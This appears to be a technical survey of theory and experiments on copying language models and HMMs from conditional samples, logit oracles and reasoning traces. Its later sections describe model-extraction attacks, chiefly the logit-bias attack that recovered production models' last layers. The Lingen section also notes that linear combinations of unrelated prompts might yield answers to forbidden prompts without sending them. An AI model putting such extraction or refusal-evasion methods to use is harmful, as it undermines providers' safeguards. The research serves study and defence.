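| Prefix | Probability that a comes next | Weight on aa | Weight on bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.722 | 1 | 0 |
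| ab | 0.432 | 0.202 | 0.798 |
| ba | 0.601 | 0.666 | 0.334 |
| bb | 0.358 | 0 | 1 |

The weights for ab come from solving 0.432 = w × 0.722 + (1 − w) × 0.358. Because the rank is 2, the same weights work for every longer completion. For instance, the probability of aaaa after ab is 0.202 times its probability after aa plus 0.798 times its probability after bb.

The choice of basis matters when the probabilities are only estimates. The prefixes ab and ba could also serve as the basis, but the future after aa would then be 1.72 times the future after ba minus 0.72 times the future after ab. An error of 0.01 in each estimate could grow to 0.024, whereas with aa and bb as the basis it would stay at or below 0.01.

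A barycentric spanner is a basis made of columns of the matrix, chosen so that every other column is a weighted sum of them with all weights between −1 and 1. One always exists, because the S columns that enclose the largest volume form one. If another column had a weight of 3 on one of these, replacing that basis column with it would triple the volume, which was already the largest possible. Liu and Moitra allow weights with absolute values up to 2, so that each swap in the search for a spanner at least doubles the volume and the search ends quickly.

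For longer strings, the algorithm estimates the probability of a completion by estimating each next-symbol distribution and multiplying the probabilities of the completion's symbols. Separate estimates of the same distribution would differ slightly, so the algorithm stores its first estimate for each prefix and reuses it whenever that prefix comes up again. The resulting probabilities are then exact for a distribution very close to the original.

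The other device deals with the enormous number of completions. To compare k prefixes, the algorithm draws m completions from the average, D, of the k distributions that follow them. For each prefix h and each of these completions f, it records

P(f | h) / (m × D(f))

Each prefix now has a list of m numbers instead of an exponentially long column. Since each prefix contributes 1/k of D, the ratio P(f | h)/D(f) can't exceed k, so no single completion can distort the list much. With enough completions, any weighted sum of the short lists has almost the same total absolute size as the corresponding sum of the full columns. The copier can therefore look for a basis among the short lists.

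### Writing a string one symbol at a time

The copy writes a string by keeping track of one weight for each basis prefix. Suppose it has written ab, so the weights are 0.202 on aa and 0.798 on bb. The probability that a comes next is

0.202 × 0.722 + 0.798 × 0.358 = 0.43

If the copy draws an a, it updates each weight by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability of a after its basis prefix and dividing by the overall probability of a. The new weights are 0.338 and 0.662, and they apply to aaa and bba, the old basis prefixes with an a added.

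The basis for three-symbol prefixes is aaa and bbb, so the copy has to replace bba with a combination of those two. Queries to the original show that the future after bba is 0.596 times the future after aaa plus 0.404 times the future after bbb. Substituting this gives weights of about 0.73 on aaa and 0.27 on bbb. Liu and Moitra call this step a change of basis. The copy can now draw the fourth symbol in the same way and continue to the end of the string.

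The copy gets the right probabilities after aba even though it stores nothing about that prefix. At each length, it needs data on at most six prefixes: the two in the basis and the four formed by adding a or b to each prefix in the previous basis. A table of all prefixes of length 99 would have 2^99 columns.

### Stopping the errors from multiplying

When the probabilities are estimated, each change of basis introduces a small error and also multiplies the existing errors. The existing errors multiply because the new weights are sums of products of old weights and estimated coefficients. If an error of one in a million doubled at every step, it would exceed 1 after 20 steps.

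The weights in the two-state example always lie between 0 and 1, so they can't grow large. In general, weights can be negative, and large positive and negative weights might almost cancel. Small weights are enough, because the basis is a spanner. So after each step, the copy could replace its current estimate, w, with the nearest distribution that small weights can produce.

This repair can fail if "nearest" refers to total variation distance. Suppose there are four possible completions, and the permitted distributions are those on the line between

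z = (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) and z′ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15)

The truth is z, but the copy's estimate w gives every completion a probability of 0.25. Every point on the line is 0.1 from w, so the copy might choose z′. But z′ is 0.2 from z, so the repair has doubled the error. The error could double again at the next step.

Liu and Moitra choose the permitted distribution x that minimizes the KL divergence KL(x‖w) instead. This is called a projection in KL divergence, and its result x\* satisfies

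KL(z‖x\*) ≤ KL(z‖w)

for every permitted z. The projection therefore can't move the estimate further from the truth, even though the copy doesn't know which permitted distribution is the true one. In the example, x\* is the midpoint of the line, (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20). The divergence from z falls from 0.041 to 0.021, and by symmetry it would have fallen by the same amount if z′ had been the truth.

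The other steps don't multiply the error either. KL divergence adds up over positions, so drawing a symbol and updating the weights can't increase the average divergence over the rest of the string. The only new error at each step comes from the estimates and the short lists, so an error of one in a million per step adds up to one in ten thousand over 100 steps.

The projection is a convex optimization problem that standard methods solve efficiently, but the copy has to solve a new one for every symbol it generates, while the original HMM needs only a few multiplications per symbol. Liu and Moitra present this as a case where extra computation at inference time provably makes a model much more accurate, and compare it to the idea behind OpenAI's o1 model.

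### What the theorem guarantees

Let the original model have rank S over strings of length T, with O possible symbols at each position. For any η between 0 and 1, the algorithm's running time and number of conditional queries are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, it outputs a copy within total variation distance η of the original. Generating a string from the copy takes time polynomial in S, O, T and log(1/η), with no further queries to the original.

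The theorem has no fidelity condition, so it covers every HMM. It also doesn't need the full-rank matrices that Hsu and colleagues require or the well-behaved determinants that Mossel and Roch require. The only change from learning with passive samples is that the copier can choose prefixes.

The polynomial is enormous, however. To reach a final distance of η, the proof sets the algorithm's internal accuracy to (0.1η/T)^10. For 100-symbol strings and η = 0.1, that is 10^−40, and estimating probabilities this accurately by counting would take far more than 10^40 queries. Real cases may need far fewer, as the 1,485 queries for noisy parity suggest, but the theorem doesn't give a practical way to copy a model. It shows that the hardness of learning HMMs comes from the copier's limited access, not from the models themselves.

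### When the copier can set only part of the prefix

The algorithm has to sample continuations of many prefixes at every length. Kakade and colleagues point out that people can sometimes provide such samples, for example when annotators continue a text from a given beginning or an expert demonstrates a task from a chosen starting point. Most current chat interfaces let a caller write the prompt but not the start of the answer.

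Partial control of the prompt can be almost useless. Suppose a copier of the noisy parity distribution can choose only the first 50 bits, and the original model generates the other 49 and the label. Setting the first 50 bits to zero leaves an ordinary noisy parity problem on the other 49. The copier can't cancel the noise by repeating the prompt, because those 49 bits will be different each time. If the generated part is long enough, the copier faces the same computational problem as with passive samples. But if the copier can set all 99 bits and the model generates only the label, it can cancel the noise by repeating prompts and learn the parity.

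*Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) studies restricted access for a different kind of query, in which the learner picks a set from a fixed list and receives a random outcome from that set. The list determines whether the distribution is learnable at all. For example, if there are four outcomes and the only sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the learner can find the relative probabilities within each pair, but it cannot find how likely one pair is compared with the other, however many queries it makes.

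### When the rank is large

The guarantee weakens as the rank grows, and some very simple behaviour has a huge rank. Suppose a model writes ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeats them. Each ten-token sequence has a different future, so the rank is 50,000^10, or about 10^47. A copier that guessed the rule could reproduce this model immediately, but Liu and Moitra's algorithm would need at least one basis prefix for every possible ten-token sequence.

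The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for a high-rank model, which could be as easy to copy as repetition or as hard as a pseudorandom function. Language models can repeat passages from their context, so low rank describes them poorly. Golowich and colleagues also consider HMMs too simple to generate meaningful language.

Their follow-up keeps the basis of prefixes but assumes low rank for the logits instead of the probabilities. A weighted sum of columns of probabilities describes a mixture, for which minimizing KL divergence is a convex problem. With logits, the copier must exponentiate the sum and rescale it to get probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex. The KL projection therefore no longer works, and Golowich and colleagues use a different method to control the errors.

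### When the prefix is rare

Liu and Moitra's algorithm finds its basis by sampling prefixes from the original model, so it may miss prefixes that the original almost never produces. They prove that the basis works for all but a small fraction of prefixes, weighted by how often the original produces them, and they count the rest as part of the permitted error.

In the password example, the algorithm would almost certainly never draw the password, and the copy would treat it like any other string. The copy would still meet the theorem's standard, since the missing behaviour has a probability of only 10^−12. Choosing prefixes doesn't help the copier find the password, because the original's output looks random until the copier has guessed nearly all of the 40 bits. The search would take on the order of 10^12 queries.

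Such errors matter if users of the copy choose their own prompts, because they may type prefixes that the original would almost never write. For example, someone who knew the password would notice the difference as soon as they typed it.

The probabilities of complete strings do not determine what follows a prefix with probability zero, but a language model computes next-token probabilities after any prefix. So two models could produce the same distribution of strings and still assign different next-token probabilities after an impossible prefix. Kakade and colleagues note that such models could even have different ranks, and therefore define a distribution by its conditional probabilities, including those after impossible prefixes.

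### Checking a copy through chosen prefixes

Checking a copy through chosen prefixes is efficient even for high-rank models. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) study how many queries a tester needs to estimate the distance between two models when the tester can choose prefixes for both. They tested their method on two inference engines running identical weights of a small Qwen model. One use of the method is to compare providers that claim to serve the same model.

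If the tester can see all next-token probabilities, the method is simple. The total variation distance between an original P and a copy Q equals the average of

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

over strings x drawn from P. For each string, the tester multiplies the next-token probabilities under each model to get P(x) and Q(x). In the toy model from the start, with a copy that never writes BA, the expression is 1 for BA and 0 for every other string. Since BA has probability 0.025, the distance is 0.025, as before.

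The expression always lies between 0 and 1, so about 1/ε² strings are enough to estimate its average to within ε. For strings of n tokens, the tester needs on the order of n/ε² queries to each model. Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 100 tokens and ε = 0.05, this is about 40,000 queries to each model, ignoring the constant.

With conditional samples, the tester has to estimate the next-token probabilities by counting, which takes about n²K/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here K is the largest number of tokens that can follow any prefix. If the models use top-k sampling with k = 20, K is about 20, and the test takes around 80 million queries. The best earlier bound was n³m/ε⁵, where m is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, that would be about 5 × 10^17 queries. The known lower bound for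 conditional samples grows only linearly in n, so even fewer queries than n²K/ε² might be enough. Testing with passive samples can take far more, on the order of 2^50 samples even to check whether an unknown distribution over 100-bit strings equals a known one.

A tester who can choose prefixes but lacks the key can also detect a copy that replaces the pseudorandom pairs with coin flips, by submitting the same x twice. The original will return the same second half both times, and coin flips almost certainly won't. A copier with this access can therefore learn that its copy has failed, even though it has no efficient way to make a better one.

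## What probabilities and logits add

Liu and Moitra's algorithm copies any low-rank distribution from conditional samples, but real language models do not have low rank. Golowich and colleagues explain that the long continuations a language model is likely to generate after one prefix have almost no probability after another. The columns of the probability table, one per prefix, therefore barely overlap, and none is a weighted sum of the others. For any practical number of sampled prefixes, the rank is about as large as the number of prefixes.

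A table of logits can have a much smaller rank. The model that writes ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeats them has a rank of about 10^47 in probabilities. To describe it with logits, we give each token a different 16-bit code. When repeating a token, the model gives each candidate a logit equal to 20 times the number of code bits that match the stored token. The right candidate matches on all 16 bits and any other on at most 15, so the right one has a probability above 0.9999999. Each logit is a weighted sum of the stored bits plus a constant. Ten tokens take 160 bits, so with the constant, 161 numbers describe the future after any prefix.

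Logits make this possible because softmax exponentiates them. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so 16 separate preferences about bits combine into a near-certain choice of one token, whereas adding probabilities only produces a mixture. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses a similar construction for n random bits followed by a copy of them. The construction needs n + 1 numbers, while the rank in probabilities is 2^n.

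### The logit matrix

The logit matrix has a column for every prefix h and a row for every pair (f, z), where f is a continuation and z is a next token. Each entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, shifted so that the logits at each position average to zero. A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of prefixes and continuations.

Converting logits to log probabilities could raise the rank, because it subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is not a linear function of the logits. Subtracting the average is linear, so it cannot raise the rank.

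Noisy parity has a low logit rank. Before the label, both bits are equally likely, so every logit is 0. With 10 percent noise, the label's logits are 1.10 for the correct value and −1.10 for the wrong one. As with probabilities, there are at most two different columns, so Golowich and colleagues put the rank at 2 or less. With centered logits, the odd column is the even column with its signs reversed, so the rank is 1. If noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn even models of logit rank 1 from passive samples.

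Low logit rank is a much stronger property than the older softmax bottleneck. A transformer computes its next-token logits by multiplying a hidden vector by a fixed matrix. A table of only the next-token logits after each prefix therefore has rank at most the length of that vector, the model's width. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) finds that this limit restricts the fit to a sample of real text only slightly. Logits of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, can match the next-token frequencies in the sample much better than the largest trained models do. The paper leaves open whether this would hold for a larger sample.

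The bottleneck does not limit the rank of the table for longer continuations. Suppose a model writes random bits and then one last bit, which a pseudorandom function computes from the others. The logits for the last bit are always (c, −c) or (−c, c), so the next-token table has rank 1. Now arrange the last bit's logits in a table with a column for each first half of the string and a row for each second half. This looks like a table of random signs, which has close to full rank. Any part of this table small enough to compute must also have a high rank, because a low rank would distinguish the function from a random one.

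### An equivalent recurrent model

A model has logit rank d exactly when a simple recurrent network with d hidden numbers can generate the same distribution. The network is an input-switched affine network (ISAN), which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 because it is easy to interpret. It keeps a vector x of d numbers and repeats two steps:

- draw the next token z from softmax(B_t x)
- replace x with A_{z,t} x

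The matrices A and B depend on the position t, and A also depends on the token just drawn. The original design used the same matrices at every position, which is also possible here with a vector T times as long, where T is the length of the string.

For noisy parity, x is a single number that starts at 1. A 1 at a secret position multiplies x by −1, and any other bit leaves it unchanged. The label's logits are 1.10x for 0 and −1.10x for 1.

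An ISAN has low logit rank. After a prefix, its state consists of d numbers, and any continuation multiplies them by fixed matrices, so all later logits are linear functions of those d numbers.

For the other direction, we choose d basis prefixes at each length and let x be the weights that express the current prefix in terms of them. When the model outputs z, the same weights apply to the basis prefixes with z added, because the new columns are the parts of the old columns whose continuations begin with z. The copy then expresses those extended prefixes in terms of the next basis, and this linear step gives the matrix A. A low-rank copy has to adjust the weights with Bayes' rule after each symbol, but with logits the weights carry over unchanged.

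### Measurements on trained models

The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues measured pieces of it. They tested OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. The main experiments used up to 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, and others used scientific papers, code, mathematics and web text. The prefixes and continuations came from different documents, so most of the combined texts change subject in the middle. For each continuation they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens, because a full table would have about 10^13 entries.

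A matrix's singular values measure the sizes of its independent components, from largest to smallest. Keeping only the r largest components gives the best rank-r approximation of the matrix. In these models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

If the exponent α is above 1/2, some fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the matrix grows, but if α is below 1/2, a small error requires a rank proportional to the size of the matrix. OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374 before training, so the low-rank structure comes from training, where it appeared early, and not from the architecture.

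But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. The corresponding bound on the relative error shrinks as r^(−0.036), so halving the bound takes a rank about 200 million times larger. The fitted exponent also tended to fall slightly as the tables grew. The experiments show that trained models have much more structure than random ones, but they are weak evidence that a matrix of manageable rank would closely approximate the full matrix.

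Golowich and colleagues also turned the approximate logits back into probabilities and measured their average KL divergence from the model's own probabilities. The divergence fell as a power of the rank for ranks between 5 and 500. The curve was almost the same for tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, which is the main reason to expect the pattern to continue in larger tables.

### Continuing a prompt through unrelated prompts

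If one column is a weighted sum of others, we should be able to continue its prefix by querying the model on the others' prefixes. Golowich and colleagues tested this with a procedure called Lingen. Given a target prompt, Lingen finds weights that express the prompt's logits in terms of the logits of 40,000 other prompts. To generate each token, it appends the text so far to each of the other prompts, gets the model's logits, sums them using the same weights every time, and samples from the softmax of the result.

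The experiment used 50 target prompts from Wikipedia on OLMo-1b and generated five continuations of 15 tokens for each. One target described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and ended with "The station is". Lingen continued with "owned by KFBL Radio and is currently simulcasting KXLP". A version that chose its weights by matching only the first next token did well at the start but soon lost coherence, so the longer continuations supply information that the softmax bottleneck does not.

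A harder test replaced the other prompts with nonsense made by shuffling tokens among them. The text became less natural but still reflected information from the target. In one continuation, for example, the Oklahoma station broadcast to Tulsa. The KL divergence from OLMo-1b's own predictions was still smaller than for an earlier training checkpoint of the model, or for the model given only the last five tokens.

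Lingen is an inefficient way to copy a model, because each 15-token continuation takes 600,000 queries, one for each token on each of 40,000 prompts. The generation step never uses the target prompt, but the fitting step needs the model's logits after the target prompt followed by each of 10,000 continuations. Golowich and colleagues suggest fitting the weights on a different, weaker model, since they found similar linear relationships across models. If this worked, someone might get a model's answer to a forbidden prompt without sending that model the prompt. They left the idea for future work.

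### Learning from a logit oracle

The October 2025 paper on sequences of logits also proves that a copier with a logit oracle can efficiently learn any model whose logit rank is exactly d. Real models have low logit rank only approximately, and in December 2025 Golowich and colleagues extended the theorem to approximate rank. They require the logits to be within ε, on average, of a matrix of rank d. The average is over prefixes and continuations drawn independently from the model, with a random token where they join and a random next token.

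Like Liu and Moitra's algorithm, this one keeps a set of basis prefixes at each length. It samples many prefixes from the original model, records their logits on a short list of test continuations, and picks a barycentric spanner as the basis. The recorded logits of every other sampled prefix are then a combination of the basis prefixes' logits, with weights between −2 and 2.

Test continuations are hard to choose. Liu and Moitra sample theirs in advance, but this can fail with logits. Suppose the logits of two tokens are (60, 0) after one prefix and (60, 30) after another. The second token has a probability of about 10^−26 in the first case and 10^−13 in the second, so samples contain only the first token either way. If the column for a third prefix is one sixtieth of one of these two columns, its logits are (1, 0) or (1, 0.5), and the second token has a probability of 0.27 or 0.38. Sampling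 after the third prefix would therefore easily reveal a difference that sampling after the first two would miss.

The algorithm therefore adds test continuations as needed. It draws fresh strings from the original, predicts their logits from the basis, and checks the predictions with the oracle. If a prediction is too far off, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the error to the list and starts again. Each added continuation covers a direction that the earlier ones largely missed. There are only d directions, so by the elliptic potential lemma, a standard result, this can happen only about d times at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

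The weights can also grow exponentially with the number of tokens. If the copy converted its weights from one basis to the next at every token, each conversion could multiply their size by the number of basis prefixes. With 100 basis prefixes and 20 tokens, the weights could grow by a factor of 10^40 and amplify any errors by the same factor. The KL projection that solves this problem for low-rank distributions is not available for logits.

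Golowich and colleagues instead solve for the weights at every position at once. Let L(h, f) be the logit of the last token of f after h and the rest of f. Let h_{s,i} be the i-th basis prefix at position s, and c_{s,i} its weight. If the copy has written y₁, y₂ and so on, it looks for weights that satisfy

Σᵢ c_{s+1,i} L(h_{s+1,i}, f) = Σᵢ c_{s,i} L(h_{s,i}, y_s f)

for every position s so far and every test continuation f, with every weight between −2 and 2. The equation requires the weights at neighboring positions to make the same predictions. All the conditions are linear in the weights, so this is a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently. A solution exists for almost every string the original would write, because the basis prefixes can express the string's true logits at each position with small weights. The errors then add up over positions and do not multiply. The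 copy has to solve a new and slightly larger program for every token.

The new algorithm also queries the oracle only on the kind of text that the low-rank assumption covers. Each query joins the beginning of one sample from the model to a piece of another, with one arbitrary token between them. This restriction matters because a model that is close to low rank only on average could have logits arbitrarily far from low rank on very improbable text. Liu and Moitra's algorithm may query such text, because it builds its queries one token at a time and small biases can compound.

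### The gap between the theorem and real models

With high probability, the algorithm outputs a copy within total variation distance ε\* of the original, as long as ε is small enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and writing V for the vocabulary size, the condition on ε and the number of queries are

ε ≤ (ε\*)^9/(T^31 d^9.5 V^4)

queries ≈ T^13 d^4 V^4/(ε\*)^4

Both are polynomial, so the algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense. For strings of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a rank of 500 and a distance of 0.1, the logits would have to be within about 10^−95 of low rank, and the copier would need about 5 × 10^51 queries.

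To see how close a real model comes, Golowich and colleagues had OLMo2-1b generate 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. They measured the average error of the best approximations they could compute, for ranks d from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as d^(−0.1), and the curve hardly changed when they used a half or a quarter of the entries.

So the theorem requires the error to fall faster than d^(−9.5), but the observed error falls only as d^(−0.1). When the rank doubles, the error must shrink by a factor of more than 700 to meet this condition, but it shrinks by only about 7 percent. Even going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces it by only 37 percent. A higher rank doesn't help, because the condition becomes stricter much faster than the error falls. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for OLMo2-1b, or for any other model whose error falls this slowly.

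Golowich and colleagues point out this gap and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the condition's dependence on d. Even then, a large practical problem would remain if the error still fell as d^(−0.1), because making it ten times smaller would require a rank ten billion times larger.

The algorithm may work better than its guarantee. A simplified version, run on the model TinyStories-8M, produced a copy of rank 4,000 that generates readable but odd children's stories. One story, which features a baby bear, includes the sentence "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Generating readable text is much easier than achieving a small total variation distance, and TinyStories-8M is tiny by current standards. Still, the result suggests that low logit rank captures something about language that low-rank distributions miss.

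### Recovering a production model's last layer

Companies used to reveal enough about logits for outsiders to recover part of a commercial model exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) by using the softmax bottleneck. A model has one logit for every token in the vocabulary, but if its width is w, all its next-token logit vectors lie in a w-dimensional space. A caller can find w by collecting the full logits for slightly more than w prompts and counting the significant singular values. The singular vectors then give the last layer, the matrix that turns hidden vectors into logits, up to an unavoidable change of coordinates.

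Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under $20 and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The last layer isn't enough to run a model, because all the earlier layers are needed to compute the hidden vectors.

The attack needed an interface that either returned all log probabilities or offered a "logit bias", a setting that raises or lowers the logit of a chosen token. With a large enough bias, a caller could push any token into the short list of top tokens and read its log probability. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google added defenses that blocked it or made it more expensive.

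Some log probabilities remained available. Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 of them from a single call reveal the number format a model uses for its logits. Converting logits to log probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so one can test a format by searching for a shift that turns all 20 values back into numbers it can represent. GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. The format reveals much less about a model than a whole layer does, and 20 values per position provide far less information than a logit oracle would. Many current models return no log probabilities, so a copier who wants them has to estimate them from samples.

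### The cost of replacing logits with samples

The copier estimates a token's small probability p by counting how often the token appears in n draws. The expected count is np and its typical error is √(np), so the relative error is 1/√(np). Getting the relative error down to 10 percent therefore takes about 100/p draws. For a token with a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million draws after the same prefix, while a copier with a logit oracle needs only one query.

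Many tokens in a vocabulary can be very unlikely at any given position. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) finds that a model's r-th largest logit is roughly a constant minus α log r for the more likely tokens, where α is another constant. The probability of the r-th most likely token is then roughly proportional to r^(−α). If α were 1.5, for example, and the pattern held far enough down the ranking, the most likely token would have a probability of about 0.38 and the thousandth about 0.000012. Estimating the thousandth token's probability to within 10 percent would take about 8 million draws, and the copier would have to repeat this for every prefix. If the interface cuts off the least likely tokens, as nucleus sampling does, the copier can't learn their logits from any number of draws.

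Golowich and colleagues give a general bound for a vocabulary of V tokens. If every centered logit is between −λ and λ, every token has a probability of at least e^(−2λ)/V, and about e^(2λ)V/ε² draws are enough to estimate all the logits to within ε. With V = 50,000, λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10^15 draws for one prefix.

Sampling at a high temperature can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Temperature τ divides every logit by τ before the softmax, so a high τ makes rare tokens more common. At τ = 10, the logits in this example shrink to between −1 and 1. The copier must estimate them ten times more precisely, because it will multiply them by 10 to recover the originals. Even so, about 4 billion draws are enough. This works only if the interface permits such high temperatures.

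### When samples are enough

Liu and Moitra's algorithm shows that, for low-rank distributions, conditional samples and exact probabilities are equivalent up to polynomial overhead. Rare continuations cause little error in this setting, because a sum of tiny probabilities with small weights is still tiny. With logits, a small weight can make a token that never appears after one prefix common after another prefix, as in the example of (60, 0) and (60, 30).

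| Type of model | With conditional samples | With a logit oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank distributions, including HMMs | efficiently learnable | efficiently learnable |
| Low logit rank, with small logits or adjustable temperature | efficiently learnable | efficiently learnable |
| Low logit rank in general | unknown | efficiently learnable |
| Pairs from a pseudorandom function | not efficiently learnable | not efficiently learnable |

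Golowich and colleagues pose the unknown entry as an open problem, and no one seems to have solved it by December 2026. They also give a reason to expect it to be difficult. Suppose a model writes n random bits and then a final bit that depends on three parities of the others, each counted as +1 or −1. The logit for the final bit is a large multiple of

3 × (first parity) − 2 × (second parity) + 2 × (third parity)

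With a logit oracle, the copier can learn the value of this sum for any string it chooses, such as 3 for one string and 1 for another. If the multiple is large enough, the final bit is practically certain, so the copier can learn from samples only whether the sum is positive, and can't tell 3 from 1.

With the values, the copier can use Kushilevitz and Mansour's 1991 algorithm, which efficiently finds the parities even when there are many. With only the signs, the copier must learn a threshold of a sum of parities from queries, and Golowich and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for that. A general method for copying models of low logit rank from conditional samples would provide one. Until someone finds such a method or rules it out, hiding log probabilities might make some of these models computationally infeasible to copy, or might only increase the work required.

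## Learning from answers when the reasoning is hidden

A reasoning model writes many intermediate tokens before it answers, and a copier may see all of them or only the answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this difference matters.

In this setting, an unknown rule maps a string of tokens to the next token. The model starts from a prompt and applies the rule T times, appending each new token to the string. The last token is the answer, and the T − 1 tokens before it are the reasoning. With chain-of-thought supervision, the learner trains on the prompt, every intermediate token and the answer. With end-to-end supervision, it trains on only the prompt and the answer. In both cases, the learner must then predict the answer to a new prompt.

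The rule stays the same at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. If the rule could change from step to step, as in an earlier framework by Malach, the number of examples needed would grow with T even if the learner were given all the reasoning.

### A parity worked out one bit at a time

Suppose a model receives 99 random bits and keeps a running parity of those in a secret set of positions. The parity starts at 0. At step i, if position i is in the secret set and bit i is 1, the model writes the opposite of its previous token. Otherwise it repeats that token. The 99th token is the answer. Suppose each step independently goes wrong with probability 0.0011. The answer is wrong if the number of mistakes is odd, which happens about 10 percent of the time.

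A copier who sees only prompts and answers has to solve noisy parity, for which no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm. A copier who also sees the reasoning steps can test one position at a time. To test whether position 40 is secret, the copier takes the traces in which bit 40 is 1 and checks how often token 40 differs from token 39. They differ about 99.9 percent of the time if the position is secret and about 0.1 percent of the time if it isn't.

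Half of all prompts have a 1 at any given position, so 20 traces give about ten observations of that position. A majority vote then has about a 99.99 percent chance of getting all 99 positions right. For 1,000 bits, 24 traces would be enough. The trace shows the effect of each secret position separately, while the answer combines them all.

### How many examples the learner needs

The usual measure of how rich a class of rules is, the VC dimension, is the largest number of prompts to which the rules can give every possible combination of outputs. For rules with binary outputs and a VC dimension of D, Joshi and colleagues show that a number of answers proportional to DT is enough for any fixed accuracy. They also show that some classes need that many. For every D and T, they construct a class in which any learner with fewer than DT/2 answers has, for some rule in the class, an error rate of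 at least 25 percent with probability at least 0.8.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simple class with this linear growth. Each rule has its own infinite sequence of bits. The rule outputs the next bit if the prompt matches the start of its sequence, and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of this class is only 1.

Suppose T is 1,000, the secret sequence begins with 1,000 zeros, and each prompt is a string of between 1 and 1,000 zeros, chosen at random. The answer to a prompt of k zeros is bit k + 1,000 of the sequence, which could be either 0 or 1. Each answer reveals only that bit, so after 99 answers the learner still has to guess on more than 90 percent of prompts. A trace from the same prompt shows bits k + 1 to k + 1,000, which include the answers to all shorter prompts. After 99 traces, the learner knows the answer to every prompt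 up to the longest one it has seen, which is about 99 percent of all prompts on average. That percentage would be about the same if T were a million.

Joshi and colleagues had proved that the number of traces needed grows at most with log T. In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on T for every class of finite VC dimension. Their argument is simplest for linear threshold rules, which output 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is large enough. The learner picks the rule that separates the observed 0s from the observed 1s by the widest margin. At most d + 1 one-step examples determine that rule, so they come from at most d + 1 traces, however long the traces are. The other traces serve as tests, and a rule that failed on more than a fraction ε of prompts would be very unlikely to pass them all. A number of traces proportional to d/ε is therefore enough.

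When the learner sees only answers, the number it needs can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear. Hanneke and colleagues get growth like √T, for example, by restricting the sequences so that a 1 can appear only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, or at a shifted copy of these positions. A stretch of T bits then contains at most about √T unknown bits. They also prove that no single measure like the VC dimension can both identify the classes with slower than linear growth and bound their rates. If a class contains finitely many rules, T hardly matters, because the number of answers needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rules.

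Reasoning traces reduce the amount of data needed by less when an adversary picks the prompts. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) counts the mistakes a learner makes when it has to answer each prompt before seeing the solution. For linear threshold rules, the best learner makes on the order of d² mistakes in the worst case, whether or not it sees the reasoning afterwards.

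### Easy steps and hard answers

The difference in computing time is larger. A trace of T tokens provides T ordinary examples, each with the string so far as the input and the next token as the label. Any efficient method of fitting a rule to single steps can therefore learn from traces. For linear threshold rules, linear programming does this in polynomial time.

Joshi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm trained only on these rules' answers can learn to predict them noticeably better than guessing, whatever form the copy takes. They assume that threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn, which follows from standard cryptographic assumptions such as the hardness of inverting RSA. The proof encodes a circuit in the weights of a single rule. The model computes the gates' outputs as it writes its tokens, and the last token is the circuit's output, so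 a copier who learned to predict that token would have learned the circuit.

This hardness does not require long reasoning. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more compact encoding that reproduces any two-layer circuit with s gates in 2s − 1 steps. With this encoding, and under a different cryptographic assumption, learning from answers is hard even if the number of steps grows extremely slowly with d. Whether it is hard for a fixed number of steps is an open question.

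Visible steps also make it possible to learn arbitrary short programs. The 2025 paper describes a class of next-token rules that can carry out any T-step computation by a Turing machine with S states. The number of traces the learner needs depends on S, which corresponds to program length, and hardly on T. Training time is polynomial in T.

### When the model samples its tokens

Real language models usually draw each token at random, so a trace shows one outcome of each step but not the probabilities behind it. Doron-Arad and colleagues extend the theory to this case in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*. The rule gives the probability that the next bit is 1, the model runs for M steps, and the learner has to estimate the probability that the last bit is 1. Its error is the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions of that bit, averaged over prompts.

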